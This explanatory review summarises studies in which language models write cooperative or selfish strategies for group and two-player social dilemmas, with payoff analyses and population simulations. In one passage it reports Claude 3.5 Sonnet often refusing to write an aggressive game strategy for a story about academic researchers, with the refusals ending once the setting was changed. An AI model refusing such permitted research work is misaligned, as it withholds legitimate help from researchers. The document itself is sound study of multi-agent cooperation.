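# Groups of exploitative and collective agents written by language models: when they cooperate and when they fail

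## The problem of exploiters in a group

Companies sell AI assistants that act for a user without asking about every step, and many of these assistants depend on the same outside services. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shared API, an interface through which one program requests data or work from another. The API's operator limits the rate of requests. An assistant can send as many requests as possible for its own user, or it can hold back so that the service stays quick. If too many assistants send as many as they can, the operator's limits take effect and everyone waits longer. The assistants do not know one another and cannot communicate to agree on a fair share. Decisions also come too fast for users to approve each one, so a user gives a general direction and the assistant works out the rest. In a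 similar real case, programs gathering training data for language models accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline with their combined traffic.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Willis and colleagues study these dilemmas by asking a language model to write strategies, which are fixed rules that choose each move based on the history of the game. Some prompts ask for a strategy that serves the group (a collective strategy), and others ask for one that serves its owner (an exploitative strategy, called "selfish" in the May 2026 revision). The researchers then fill groups with different numbers of each and measure how well everyone does as the number of exploiters rises. Theorists of cooperation had already asked whether a group with many exploiters can do well, and their answer for large groups is fairly discouraging,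 though not hopeless.

### One round and many

In game theory, a player cooperates when it makes the move that serves the group and defects when it makes the move that serves itself. Willis and colleagues include a small example in their prompt to the models. Six players hold one unit each, and each can keep the unit or contribute it to a common project. The project doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all six players, including those who contributed nothing. Everyone ends with 1 if all keep and with 2 if all contribute. If three contribute and three keep, the contributors end with 1 and the keepers with 2. A player gets back only a third of the unit it contributes, so it does better by two thirds of a unit if it keeps, whatever the others do. Economists call it free-riding when a player takes a share without contributing. If all six players reason this way, each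 ends with 1 when they could each have had 2.

That holds for a single round. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times and can respond to earlier moves, so a selfish player has to consider how defecting now will affect its later payoffs. The effect is clearest with two players. If the project multiplies contributions by 1.5, two contributors get 1.5 each and two keepers get 1 each, while a lone contributor gets 0.75 and its partner gets 1.75. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player case. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Over 20 rounds, a constant defector earns 1.75 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 20.75. A constant cooperator earns 30, so a player who cares only about its own total should cooperate here.

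Cooperation can unravel when the players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so a selfish player defects in it (and in the example earns 30.25 instead of 30). If both players foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2016) points out that standard theory therefore predicts defection in every round of a game with a known end, but people in experiments do not behave that way. Later theory partly explains this by showing that even selfish players do well to cooperate early on if they think their partner is likely enough to reciprocate. The games that Willis and colleagues use have a known end, after 20 rounds, and the exploitative strategies in them almost always defect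 in the final round.

A second difficulty is getting cooperation started. Where everyone else defects, a lone tit-for-tat player loses a little in the first round with each partner and gains nothing afterwards. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in 1981 that this obstacle is small when players interact in pairs, because tit-for-tat players need only a modest chance of meeting each other. The payoffs above support their argument: two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, two defectors earn 20 each, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector earns 19.75. A tit-for-tat player therefore does better than the defectors even if only one in forty of its encounters is with another tit-for-tat player.

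For pairs, the theory explains well when cooperation can benefit the players, but it is less good at predicting what they will do. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) find that models of reciprocity describe well the situations in which people cooperate, but have trouble predicting which strategies people use when a game has no fixed end. There is little reason to expect better predictions for rules that a language model writes, so it makes sense to run those rules and observe what happens.

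### Why large groups are harder

The natural extension of tit for tat to a group is a threshold rule, under which a player cooperates in the first round and afterwards only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. A player who follows such a rule is a conditional cooperator. Many people seem to be conditional cooperators. Ozono and colleagues cite an experiment in which 51% of participants were.

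N. V. Joshi (1987) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1988) studied how many cooperators count as "enough" for a player to keep cooperating. In *When is bigger better?*, Powers and Lehmann (2016) summarise the result that, if groups form at random, the only threshold rule that can persist in the long run is the one that requires all the others to cooperate. In the six-player example, suppose five players keep contributing as long as at least three of the others did. The sixth can free-ride forever, because each of the five still sees four contributors, and it earns about 2.67 a round instead of 2. If the five require full cooperation instead, the free rider gains once and then everyone drops to 1, so a selfish player who understands the rule will contribute. But under this rule, a single player who doesn't understand it, or who makes one mistake, ends cooperation for all six.

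The strict rule also depends on a group having no non-cooperators, which quickly becomes less likely as groups grow. Suppose nine agents in ten follow the rule and groups form at random. In a group of four, a conditional cooperator is grouped only with others like it 73% of the time. In a group of 16 the figure is 21%, and in a group of 64 it is about one in 760. Experimenters use the term "bad apple" for a single non-cooperator whose presence makes willing people stop cooperating, and larger groups are more likely to contain one.

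In a pair, defecting against a defector hurts only the defector, but in a group it hurts everyone who shares in the project. Ozono and colleagues illustrate this with three players who can each give up to 10. Two give 10 and the third gives nothing. In the next round, the two might give 10 again to reward each other, 0 to punish the free rider, or about 5 as a compromise. If one gives 5 and the other gives 0, the one who gave 5 is hurt by a punishment meant for the free rider and has good reason to give less from then on. Reciprocators can therefore ruin cooperation among themselves even if the free rider's behavior doesn't change.

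Experiments with people support this account. In *Think global, act local*, participants in a large public goods game could withhold cooperation from particular neighbours who gave less than they did. Low contributors then gave more, and contributions to the whole group held steady, even in very large groups. Without that option, in the control condition, contributions fell over time. This is strong evidence that much of the decline comes from being unable to respond to low contributors individually, and that large groups need not decline just because of their size. Ozono and colleagues tested a different remedy with 168 students in groups of four, a common ceiling on contributions that rose when everyone met it and fell to the lowest contribution when someone did not. Average earnings over 20 rounds were 2,643 points with the ceiling and 2,274 without it, and a ceiling that players could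 ignore made almost no difference. Ozono and colleagues attribute the gain to better coordination among reciprocators. But a binding ceiling also limits how much a free rider can take from generous players in the early rounds, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The assistants on the shared service have neither remedy, and they see at most how many others held back, not which ones.

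Each agent's influence also shrinks as the group grows. Powers and Lehmann estimate that in a repeated group game, the response a player can expect to its own move falls roughly in proportion to one over the group size, because the others can react only to the total. They stress that this happens even with perfect memory, so it also applies to programs, which can easily store every past round. The share of its own contribution that a player gets back falls at the same rate. If a project doubles contributions, each unit returns a third of a unit to its contributor in a group of six, but less than a hundredth in a group of 256. Both effects push a selfish agent towards defection. They are weaker where a project needs a minimum number of contributors, because one more can then determine whether it succeeds. Simulations in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer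 games* are consistent with this. In small groups, reciprocal strategies fare much as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, and their success depends critically on group size.

In *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (2019), Boyd and Schonmann find that the prospects for cooperation are somewhat better than Boyd's 1988 model implied. A rare conditional cooperator does better than the defectors around it if the benefit of a successful group, multiplied by the chance of having enough cooperators as partners, exceeds the cost of cooperating. The 1988 model allowed for some clustering of cooperators, but it drew each partner independently. In real populations, whatever puts one cooperator in a group tends to bring others too, so cooperators are more concentrated in some groups than independent draws would predict. Suppose a conditional cooperator in a group of 64 can expect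 a quarter of its partners to be conditional cooperators, and needs half. If partners are drawn independently, the chance of reaching half is about one in 100,000. With the distribution that Boyd and Schonmann derive for populations whose members mostly stay where they were born, it is one in eight.

Populations with the same average share of exploiters can therefore have very different outcomes. This finding carries over only partly to AI assistants, because nobody knows how much users with similar assistants end up sharing the same services. Still, it means the average is a poor guide, and it is more useful to look at the mix within each group.

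### What has to go right

Willis and colleagues state that for a group with many exploiters to reach a good outcome, exploitative agents have to recognise when cooperation benefits them, and collective agents have to resist exploitation without giving up on cooperation too early. The theory explains why both are difficult. An exploitative agent gains from cooperating only when its move affects whether others keep cooperating. In a large group, its move often has no such effect, and any effect is seldom obvious. A collective agent has to choose between tolerating free riders, who then have no reason to change, and no longer cooperating, which punishes other cooperators too.

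Willis and colleagues print the most typical collective and selfish strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote for the doubling project. The collective strategy contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half the group, itself included, contributed in the previous round. The selfish strategy keeps its unit at first and starts contributing only after two consecutive rounds in which at least half of its opponents contributed. It stops permanently after two consecutive bad rounds, and it always defects at the end.

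In a group of six with three copies of each strategy, the code has the three collective copies contribute for two rounds. In response, the three selfish copies join them, and all six contribute from the third round to the nineteenth. The selfish copies end with 40 units each and the collective ones with 37. If the group instead has two collective copies and four selfish ones, two contributors are too few for either rule, so everyone defects from the second round on and nobody ends with more than 21 units.

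The selfish rule earns less than it could in that second group because it responds to cooperation but never starts it. If one of the four selfish copies had contributed from the start and kept contributing, the two collective copies would have continued, the other three selfish copies would have joined, and the one that went first would have finished with 37.

The collective rule was right to stop cooperating here, since its two copies could not have won the others over by persisting. But the rule can also leave a group of cooperators stuck. If a fault made four of six collective copies defect once, each copy would then wait for the others to cooperate again, and none ever would. The typical collective strategy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model, defects after a bad round, then tries cooperation again with an even chance each round until close to the end. A group using this strategy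 can recover, but it wastes some contributions when the others really are exploiters.

Willis and colleagues examine both conditions in what they call self-play, meaning that all the strategies in a group come from the same model. The term usually refers to a way of training. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself many times and adjusting after the results. The study involves no training, and no strategy changes between games. Unlike in the worked example, most of the strategies are not copies of one another, because the model writes each one in a separate request. A self-play group resembles a service on which every user has bought the same company's assistant and some of them have told it to look after itself.

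## How strategies are written and groups are tested

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas earlier researchers had asked for one move at a time. Willis and colleagues extended the method to groups in a study released on 18 February 2026 and revised in May. The revision changed the models, the prompts and some of the measures, but not the basic method.

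### From a prompt to a program

In the May version, Willis and colleagues begin each request with the rules of one of three games. The public goods game is the doubling project with any number of players. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the group gives up one unit each, and no benefit otherwise. In the common-pool game, the players harvest from a stock that regrows, such as a forest, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator.

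The prompt gives the group size, the number of rounds and the multiplier only as symbols, with a worked example for six players, so the model has to write a rule that works for any values. In the public goods game, the typical selfish strategy written by Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, can cooperate only once at least two opponents have cooperated, whether the group has 4 members or 256. The typical selfish strategy written by GPT-5.4 Mini instead requires half of its opponents to have cooperated.

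The prompt also states that all players know the rules, cannot communicate, and see after each round how many opponents cooperated, but not which ones. It describes the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems, with no shared norms, but in self-play all the strategies come from one model. The prompt therefore gives a model no reason to write strategies that rely on meeting others like them. Self-play measures how well a model's strategies happen to work together, and a model told that it would face its own strategies might write different ones.

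The model then has to design a strategy that fits a given attitude. It must specify when the strategy cooperates and what it does in special cases such as the first and last rounds. Every prompt mentions the last round, which may encourage some of the defection there, although a selfish player has good reason to defect at the end anyway.

Willis and colleagues use four different words for each attitude, so that the results do not depend on a single word. The collective words are "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and the selfish words are "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish". Each model writes 128 strategies per word in each game, or 512 per attitude. Across both attitudes, three models and three games, the total is 9,216. The third model is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All three are among their makers' smaller and cheaper models, and Willis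 and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort to limit the cost, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

The model first describes a strategy in ordinary language, with optional pseudocode. In a second request, the same model turns its description into a Python program that takes the history of the game and returns a move. The program can look up its own past moves and payoffs and the number of opponents who cooperated in each round. Willis and colleagues separate the two steps so that the model chooses a strategy before writing the program, and so that a person can read what the strategy is meant to do.

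Willis and colleagues then check that the program is valid Python and runs without errors on a set of sample histories. If it fails, they discard it and have the model translate the same description again, so that the check does not favor one kind of strategy over another. Nearly all programs passed the first time. They do not check whether the program matches its description or makes strategic sense, and they keep faulty logic on purpose to see what the models really produce. For example, if a model describes a forgiving strategy but mistakenly codes an unforgiving one, they use the unforgiving program.

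### Why the strategies are fixed

The more common test is live play, in which the model chooses a move every round. Willis and colleagues prefer written strategies for several reasons. In live play, models sometimes fail to notice even simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies their moves, so a poor result may come from misreading the history rather than from bad strategy. A program that counts cooperators does not have this problem. Developers can also read a written strategy, test it and reject it before anyone uses it.

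The other reason to use written strategies is that they require far fewer requests to the model. Testing every mix of one model's strategies in one game takes about 281 million moves, and live play would require a request for each one. Written strategies require two requests each, or about 2,000 for the 1,024 strategies involved, and ordinary computers then run the games. Generating all the strategies took one to two days, and each of the study's three analyses took a few hours on one server. Willis and colleagues believe they are the first to study language models in social dilemmas with hundreds of agents, which would hardly have been feasible with live play.

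A fixed strategy can still respond to other players because it takes the whole history into account. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini's typical selfish strategy starts cooperating when enough others do. But a fixed strategy cannot respond sensibly to a situation its author did not plan for, and it does not learn from one game to the next. It also cannot talk to other players. Negotiation might change the outcome, but Willis and colleagues reply that communication may be impractical in large groups.

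A model might not act in live play as its written strategy does. An assistant that decides afresh each time might forgive more readily than its program, or lose track of the history and defect by accident. The study does not compare the two, so its results apply most directly to assistants that run on a policy set in advance and are weaker evidence about the others.

### Testing every mix

In the self-play sweep, Willis and colleagues form groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one model's strategies. For each size they test every composition, meaning every split between collective and selfish strategies, from all collective to all selfish. A group of 4 has 5 compositions, and a group of 256 has 257. For each composition they draw strategies at random from the two sets, never using the same one twice in a group, and have them play 20 rounds. They repeat this 200 times with new draws, for a total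 of 68,800 games for each model in each type of game.

Testing every composition makes it possible to see at which share of exploiters an outcome changes. The minimum standard in these tests is that a model's collective strategies should do well when they are in the majority. Ideally, welfare should also fall gradually as the share of exploiters grows.

The 200 repetitions are less informative for the largest groups because these groups overlap heavily. A group of 256 collective strategies uses half of the 512 available, so two such groups have 128 strategies in common on average. Agreement between the repetitions is therefore only weak evidence about how a new set of 512 strategies would behave.

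### Welfare efficiency

To compare games and group sizes, Willis and colleagues add up the payoffs of all players over all rounds and rescale the total. If *U* is the group's total, and *U*min and *U*max are the lowest and highest totals possible in that game, then

welfare efficiency = (*U* − *U*min) / (*U*max − *U*min)

The result is 0 for the worst possible total and 1 for the best. In the public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount to the total, so welfare efficiency is the share of all moves that are contributions. In the earlier group of six, with three copies each of GPT-5.4 Mini's typical collective and selfish strategies, the members make 111 of 120 possible contributions, for an efficiency of 0.93. With two collective copies and four selfish ones, they make only two contributions in total, and the efficiency is 0.02.

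The same score can mean different things in different games, because the best and worst outcomes are not always full cooperation and full defection. The payoff rules give these values for 20 rounds:

| Game | Group size | Everyone always cooperates | Everyone always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | any | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Collective risk | 256 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
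| Common pool | any | 0.95 | 0.00 |

In the collective-risk game, the group's total is highest when exactly half the members contribute, because any further contribution is wasted. It is lowest when the group falls one contributor short, because nearly half the members then contribute for no benefit. A group in which nobody contributes does better than that, so a large group that scores 0.25 may have no cooperation at all. A group in which half the members never contribute could still score 1, so a few exploiters need not lower the score. In the common-pool game, the total is highest when everyone holds back until the last round and then takes as much as they can, since nobody needs the stock afterwards.

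Welfare efficiency also doesn't measure how payoffs are divided. A group can score high while some agents exploit others, as long as the exploiters cooperate often enough to keep the total payoff high. In the group that scores 0.93, the selfish copies still earn more than the collective ones.

### Behavioural fingerprints

The sweep measures outcomes, but it does not reveal how a strategy would respond to opponents that it never meets. For this, the May version has what Willis and colleagues call behavioural fingerprinting. They place each strategy in a four-player game of seven rounds and record its response to everything its opponents could do. With three opponents, the number of cooperators in a round is 0, 1, 2 or 3. There is one possible history before the first round (an empty one), four before the second, 16 before the third, and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh:

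1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461

Some strategies make random choices, so Willis and colleagues run each case 30 times and record how often the strategy cooperates. The fingerprint is the resulting list of 5,461 rates.

Averaged over all these histories in the public goods game, the strategies cooperate at the following rates:

| Model | Collective | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
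| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

The attitude words clearly make a large difference. But the percentages count every history equally, however unlikely it is, so they don't predict how often the strategies cooperate in a real group. For example, if all four players use GPT-5.4 Mini's typical collective strategy, they contribute in every round. But the strategy's average over the 5,461 histories is only 67%, because in many of them the opponents contribute too little.

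The selfish rates are low partly because three quarters of the histories lead into the final round, where selfish strategies almost always defect. A strategy that cooperated in every round except the last would average 25%. The typical selfish strategy of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates about 19% of the time in the third to sixth rounds and never in the others, so its average is below 5%. The same effect lowers Gemini's collective rate, because its collective strategies also tend to defect in the last round of the public goods game, unlike those of the other two models.

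Willis and colleagues measure how far apart a model's two sets are by averaging the fingerprints in each set and taking the distance between the averages. They divide this by the typical distance between a strategy and the average of its own set, so a value of 1 means the gap between the attitudes is as large as the usual variation within them. Gemini's sets are the closest together in all three games. In the public goods game, for example, its strategies for "prosocial" are 1.33 from its selfish set, compared with 2.53 for Claude and 2.25 for GPT-5.4 Mini. In the common-pool game the distances are 0.68 for Gemini, 0.75 for Claude and 1.66 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so for Gemini and Claude the gap between the attitudes is smaller than the usual variation within them.

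A small distance may mean that the selfish strategies readily cooperate, which is good for a group, or that the collective ones do not, which is bad. For Gemini it means both, and only the sweep can show which matters more. Willis and colleagues also measure how varied the strategies within a set are, which is useful because if a model writes nearly the same strategy every time, the members of a group will all make the same mistake.

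### What changed between February and May

The two versions differ enough that it matters which one a result comes from.

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
| Attitude words | "exploitative" and "collective" | four selfish and four collective words |
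| What players can see, according to the prompt | every player's past moves and payoffs | how many opponents cooperated |
| Variety within a set | average distance between strategies, not rescaled | the same distance, rescaled so that 1 matches random fingerprints |
| Imitation results | how many runs each model and attitude won | average shares of the population |

The May version also changes the rule by which simulated users copy one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both versions, so only its results can be compared without a change of model. Even then, a difference could come from the attitude words, the rest of the prompt or the rules of the simulation.

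The change in what players can see probably matters less than it seems, because even a player that knows who the free rider is cannot punish it without hurting the rest of the group. Individual records could still help a player tell one persistent free rider from several players who each made a mistake, and a collective strategy might forgive the mistakes.

The February prompt also stated that standard game theory assumptions hold and announced a tournament against strategies from other AI systems. The May prompt omits both statements. These statements might lead a model to treat the game as a contest or to follow the textbook argument for defection, but no experiment in either version isolates their effect.

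Willis and colleagues reported in February that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents seek individual gain. This was one of the February version's main claims, and it depends on that version's wider choice of models. The May version uses only three models, all recent, so it is poorly suited to testing the claim, and its abstract does not repeat it.

### How much depends on the wording

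In February, Willis and colleagues acknowledged that they had not defined the attitude words they gave the models. Two models might therefore behave differently because they interpret "collective" differently, not because one is better at strategy. In May, they used four words for each attitude, which let them check whether each word fit its attitude. They divided the distance between a word's strategies and those for the other three words of the same attitude by the distance to the strategies for the opposite attitude. A ratio below 1 means the word's strategies are closer to those of its own attitude, so the word belongs in that group.

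Every word passes in every game, except that "collective" fails in the common-pool game for all three models, with ratios of 1.60 for Claude, 1.34 for Gemini and 1.05 for GPT-5.4 Mini. In that game, where players manage a shared stock, each model's "collective" strategies behaved more like its selfish strategies than like its altruistic, benevolent and prosocial ones. For Gemini, "collective" only just passes in the public goods game, at 0.95. The ratios for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" are at most 0.49 in every game.

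This may be because "altruistic" and "benevolent" suggest generosity whatever others do, while "collective" suggests looking after a group, which can include defecting against people who abuse it. Willis and colleagues do not test this explanation. The finding is a problem for the February results, in which "collective" was the only word for that attitude. February's collective strategies may have been less generous on average than the May ones, especially in the common-pool game. They were not necessarily bad for the group, since Claude's achieved the best possible outcome in that game at every group size.

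The word "exploitative" raises a similar problem, because it is not one of the four selfish words used in May. It suggests taking advantage of others, which "individualistic" does not, so the February strategies may be harsher than the May ones because of the wording alone.

In the February version, Willis and colleagues also tested a different prompt. They took a prompt for the public goods game from a study by Piedrahita and colleagues, adapted it to their own rules and had the six models write 128 strategies with it. DeepSeek R1's strategies changed noticeably and Llama 3.1 70B's changed somewhat, while the old and new strategies of the other four models largely overlapped. This suggests that the wording of the game's description matters little for most of the models. The test could not detect the effects of the attitude words or the sentence about a tournament, because the new prompt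 kept both.

In the prompt printed in the February appendix, the attitude word is a blank to fill in, but the line that should repeat it tells the model to "align with the collective mindset". If the models received that line as printed, the exploitative prompts contradicted themselves. The alternative February prompt and the May prompt both have a blank there, so the mistake may be only in the appendix. Checking the code that Willis and colleagues released could settle this. The printed line alone is not a good reason to discount the February results, and Claude's exploitative strategies, at least, defected consistently.

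## Two players: aggressive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Willis and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in their January 2025 study of the prisoner's dilemma. Each match has only two players, so the incentives are simple enough that one can calculate the share of exploiters at which cooperation stops being advantageous.

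### The tournament

In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A match lasts 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes, "aggressive", "cooperative" and "neutral". ChatGPT-4o then turned both models' strategies into Python, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. Willis and colleagues corrected bugs by hand where a strategy's intention was clear, but did not do this in the 2026 study.

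They repeated this with three styles of prompt. The default prompt describes the game in game theory terms. In the self-refinement style, the model lists criticisms of its default strategy, then rewrites it. The prose style disguises the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. The model plans for the story, then converts its plan into a strategy for the game. One story was about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

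The cooperative and neutral strategies are nearly the same. Both usually play roughly tit for tat, so they cooperate with each other almost all the time. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either can't distinguish the two attitudes in this game or lean towards cooperation even when prompted to be neutral, perhaps because of how their makers trained them. The aggressive strategies usually start by defecting. Under the default prompt, those written by ChatGPT-4o cooperate in about 26% of rounds against cooperative opponents, and those written by Claude in about 15%.

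ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscore a cooperative strategy by 2.09 points a round to 1.55, but they would have scored about 3 by cooperating. A player who cared only about its own total would prefer 3, so "aggressive" does not mean quite the same as "selfish". These results may therefore understate how well a sensible self-interested strategy can do.

### When aggression pays

The average payoffs per round, without noise, are as follows:

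| Strategies | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default: aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| ChatGPT-4o, default: cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default: aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default: cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-refined: aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-refined: cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 |

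Suppose a large population contains only aggressive and cooperative players, and a share *p* of them are aggressive. With ChatGPT-4o's default strategies, a player who meets the others at random earns on average

aggressive: 1.81*p* + 2.09(1 − *p*)

cooperative: 1.55*p* + 3.00(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when 0.26*p* = 0.91(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.91 / 1.17, or about 78%. Cooperation scores higher below that share and aggression above it. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 91%. Claude's aggressive strategies do much worse against cooperative ones than ChatGPT-4o's do, so cooperation scores higher even with only a few cooperative partners. With self-refinement, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies score higher than its aggressive ones against both kinds of opponent, and therefore at every share.

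The break-even share of 78% is a tipping point. If successful players multiply, a population with a smaller share of aggressive players moves towards full cooperation, and one with a larger share moves towards full aggression. Everyone in an all-aggressive population earns 1.81 when they could earn 3 by all cooperating, but a single player who switches to cooperation earns only 1.55. A lone tit-for-tat player faces the same obstacle among defectors, but overcoming it here takes a much larger minority.

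### The Moran process

Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a model from population genetics, to simulate how populations change over time. A population has 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. In every match, each player randomly draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude. Once everyone has played everyone else, the simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and gives that player's attitude to another player picked at random. An attitude that dies out cannot return, and the simulation repeats the procedure until all 12 players have the same attitude.

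The chance that aggression takes over depends only on the payoffs and the starting numbers. Treat the cooperative and neutral players as one type, and let *r*ₖ be the total payoff of one of them divided by that of an aggressive player when *k* of the 12 are aggressive. Starting from eight aggressive players, the chance that all 12 end up aggressive is

(1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂…*r*₇) / (1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂…*r*₁₁)

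If the attitudes earn the same, every *r* is 1 and the chance is 8/12, or 67%. A result below 67% therefore means aggression is at a disadvantage, even if it wins more than half the time.

Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times for each setting. These are the percentages of runs without noise that ended with only aggressive players:

| Model and prompt | Starting with 4 aggressive | Starting with 8 aggressive |
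|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-refined | 19% | 49% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-refined | 16% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14% | 41% |

The payoffs explain these results well. With the published payoffs, the formula gives eight aggressive players a 61% chance of taking over with ChatGPT-4o's default strategies, 49% with its self-refined ones and 36% with Claude's default ones. The simulations gave 66%, 49% and 36%, each uncertain by about five points with 100 runs. The result for ChatGPT-4o's default strategies is close to chance because all three attitudes earn practically the same in a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, which is almost exactly at the tipping point.

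The percentages also depend heavily on chance. ChatGPT-4o's self-refined aggressive strategies earn about 12% less than the others whatever the mix of players, yet they take over in half the runs that start with eight of them. In a population of 12, a few lucky draws are enough to eliminate a minority of four. If the population were a hundred times as large, with the same payoffs and starting shares, cooperative and neutral players would take over almost every time, even with ChatGPT-4o's default strategies. The simulations are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often real systems would become aggressive.

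The process also does not closely resemble users choosing between assistants. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that a Moran process has no step at which a player decides whether to accept a new strategy. In the simulation, a player who is doing well can receive the attitude of one who is doing worse. A user with a satisfactory assistant would presumably refuse such a change.

### Newer models

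Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran the same protocol in May on four newer models. The 500 runs per setting reduce the uncertainty to about two percentage points. The table gives the percentage of runs that started with eight aggressive players and ended with only aggressive players, first without noise and then with a 10% chance that each move is reversed.

| Model | Default | Prose | Self-refined |
|---|---|---|---|
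| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12%, 60% | 32%, 64% | 59%, 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24%, 61% | 65%, 77% | 56%, 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36%, 63% | 60%, 70% | 62%, 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22%, 52% | 46%, 66% | 28%, 60% |

Without noise, the results range from 12% to 65%, all below the 67% expected by chance. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the cooperative strategies earn more than the aggressive ones against both kinds of opponent, so there is no tipping point between the two. The three exceptions are Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a tipping point at about 72% with the prose prompt and 98% with self-refinement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has one at about 77% with the prose prompt. So newer models are not generally worse at cooperating in pairs, but these results don't show how they do in large groups.

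Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure because its default aggressive strategies defect against each other in every round and earn 1.00, while a cooperative strategy earns 1.89 against them. A minority of cooperators can therefore grow even when almost everyone else is aggressive. The payoffs and cooperation rates are consistent with about three fifths of the pairings between an aggressive and a cooperative strategy ending in alternation, where one player defects while the other cooperates, then they swap in the next round, so each averages 2.5. Tit for tat alternates in this way with a version of itself that starts by defecting, while two copies of that version defect forever.

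In this study, each maker's own model coded its strategies, so coding mistakes could make a model look more or less aggressive. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies of four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. When runs started with eight aggressive players, 17% to 70% ended all-aggressive without noise, and 55% to 80% with it. The average without noise was about 42% in both studies. To test whether the choice of coder mattered, Zúñiga Bolívar also had DeepSeek V4 recode a tenth of the strategies. This changed the frequency of aggressive takeovers from a balanced start by at most four percentage points. However, recoding so few strategies could not have changed the results much, so the test is only weak evidence that the choice of coder doesn't matter.

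The differences between makers are large enough to matter to a developer choosing a model. With the default prompt and a balanced start, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Kimi K2.5, 8% for GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the prompt can matter more than the maker. When eight players started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt and 59% with the self-refined prompt. That difference is larger than any between the four newer Western models under the default prompt.

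### Why noise shelters exploiters

Noise simulates mistakes in carrying out a decision by giving each player's move a 10% chance of being reversed. The other player can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in all twelve combinations that Zúñiga Bolívar tested in May.

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and the first then retaliates in turn. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, notes that a single accident can start an endless series of such exchanges. Another accident may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. If the match lasts long enough, all four combinations of moves become equally common at any error rate below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the resulting payoff as the average of the four possible payoffs,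 (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

A constant defector, by contrast, gains from noise. Some of its moves accidentally turn into cooperation, which tit for tat then copies, and tit for tat also cooperates by accident. Together these make tit for tat cooperate with a defector in 18% of rounds, compared with once in 1,000 without noise. The payoffs per round then change as follows:

| Pairing | Without noise | With 10% noise |
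|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Tit for tat against a defector | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| A defector against tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| A defector against a defector | 1.00 | 1.29 |

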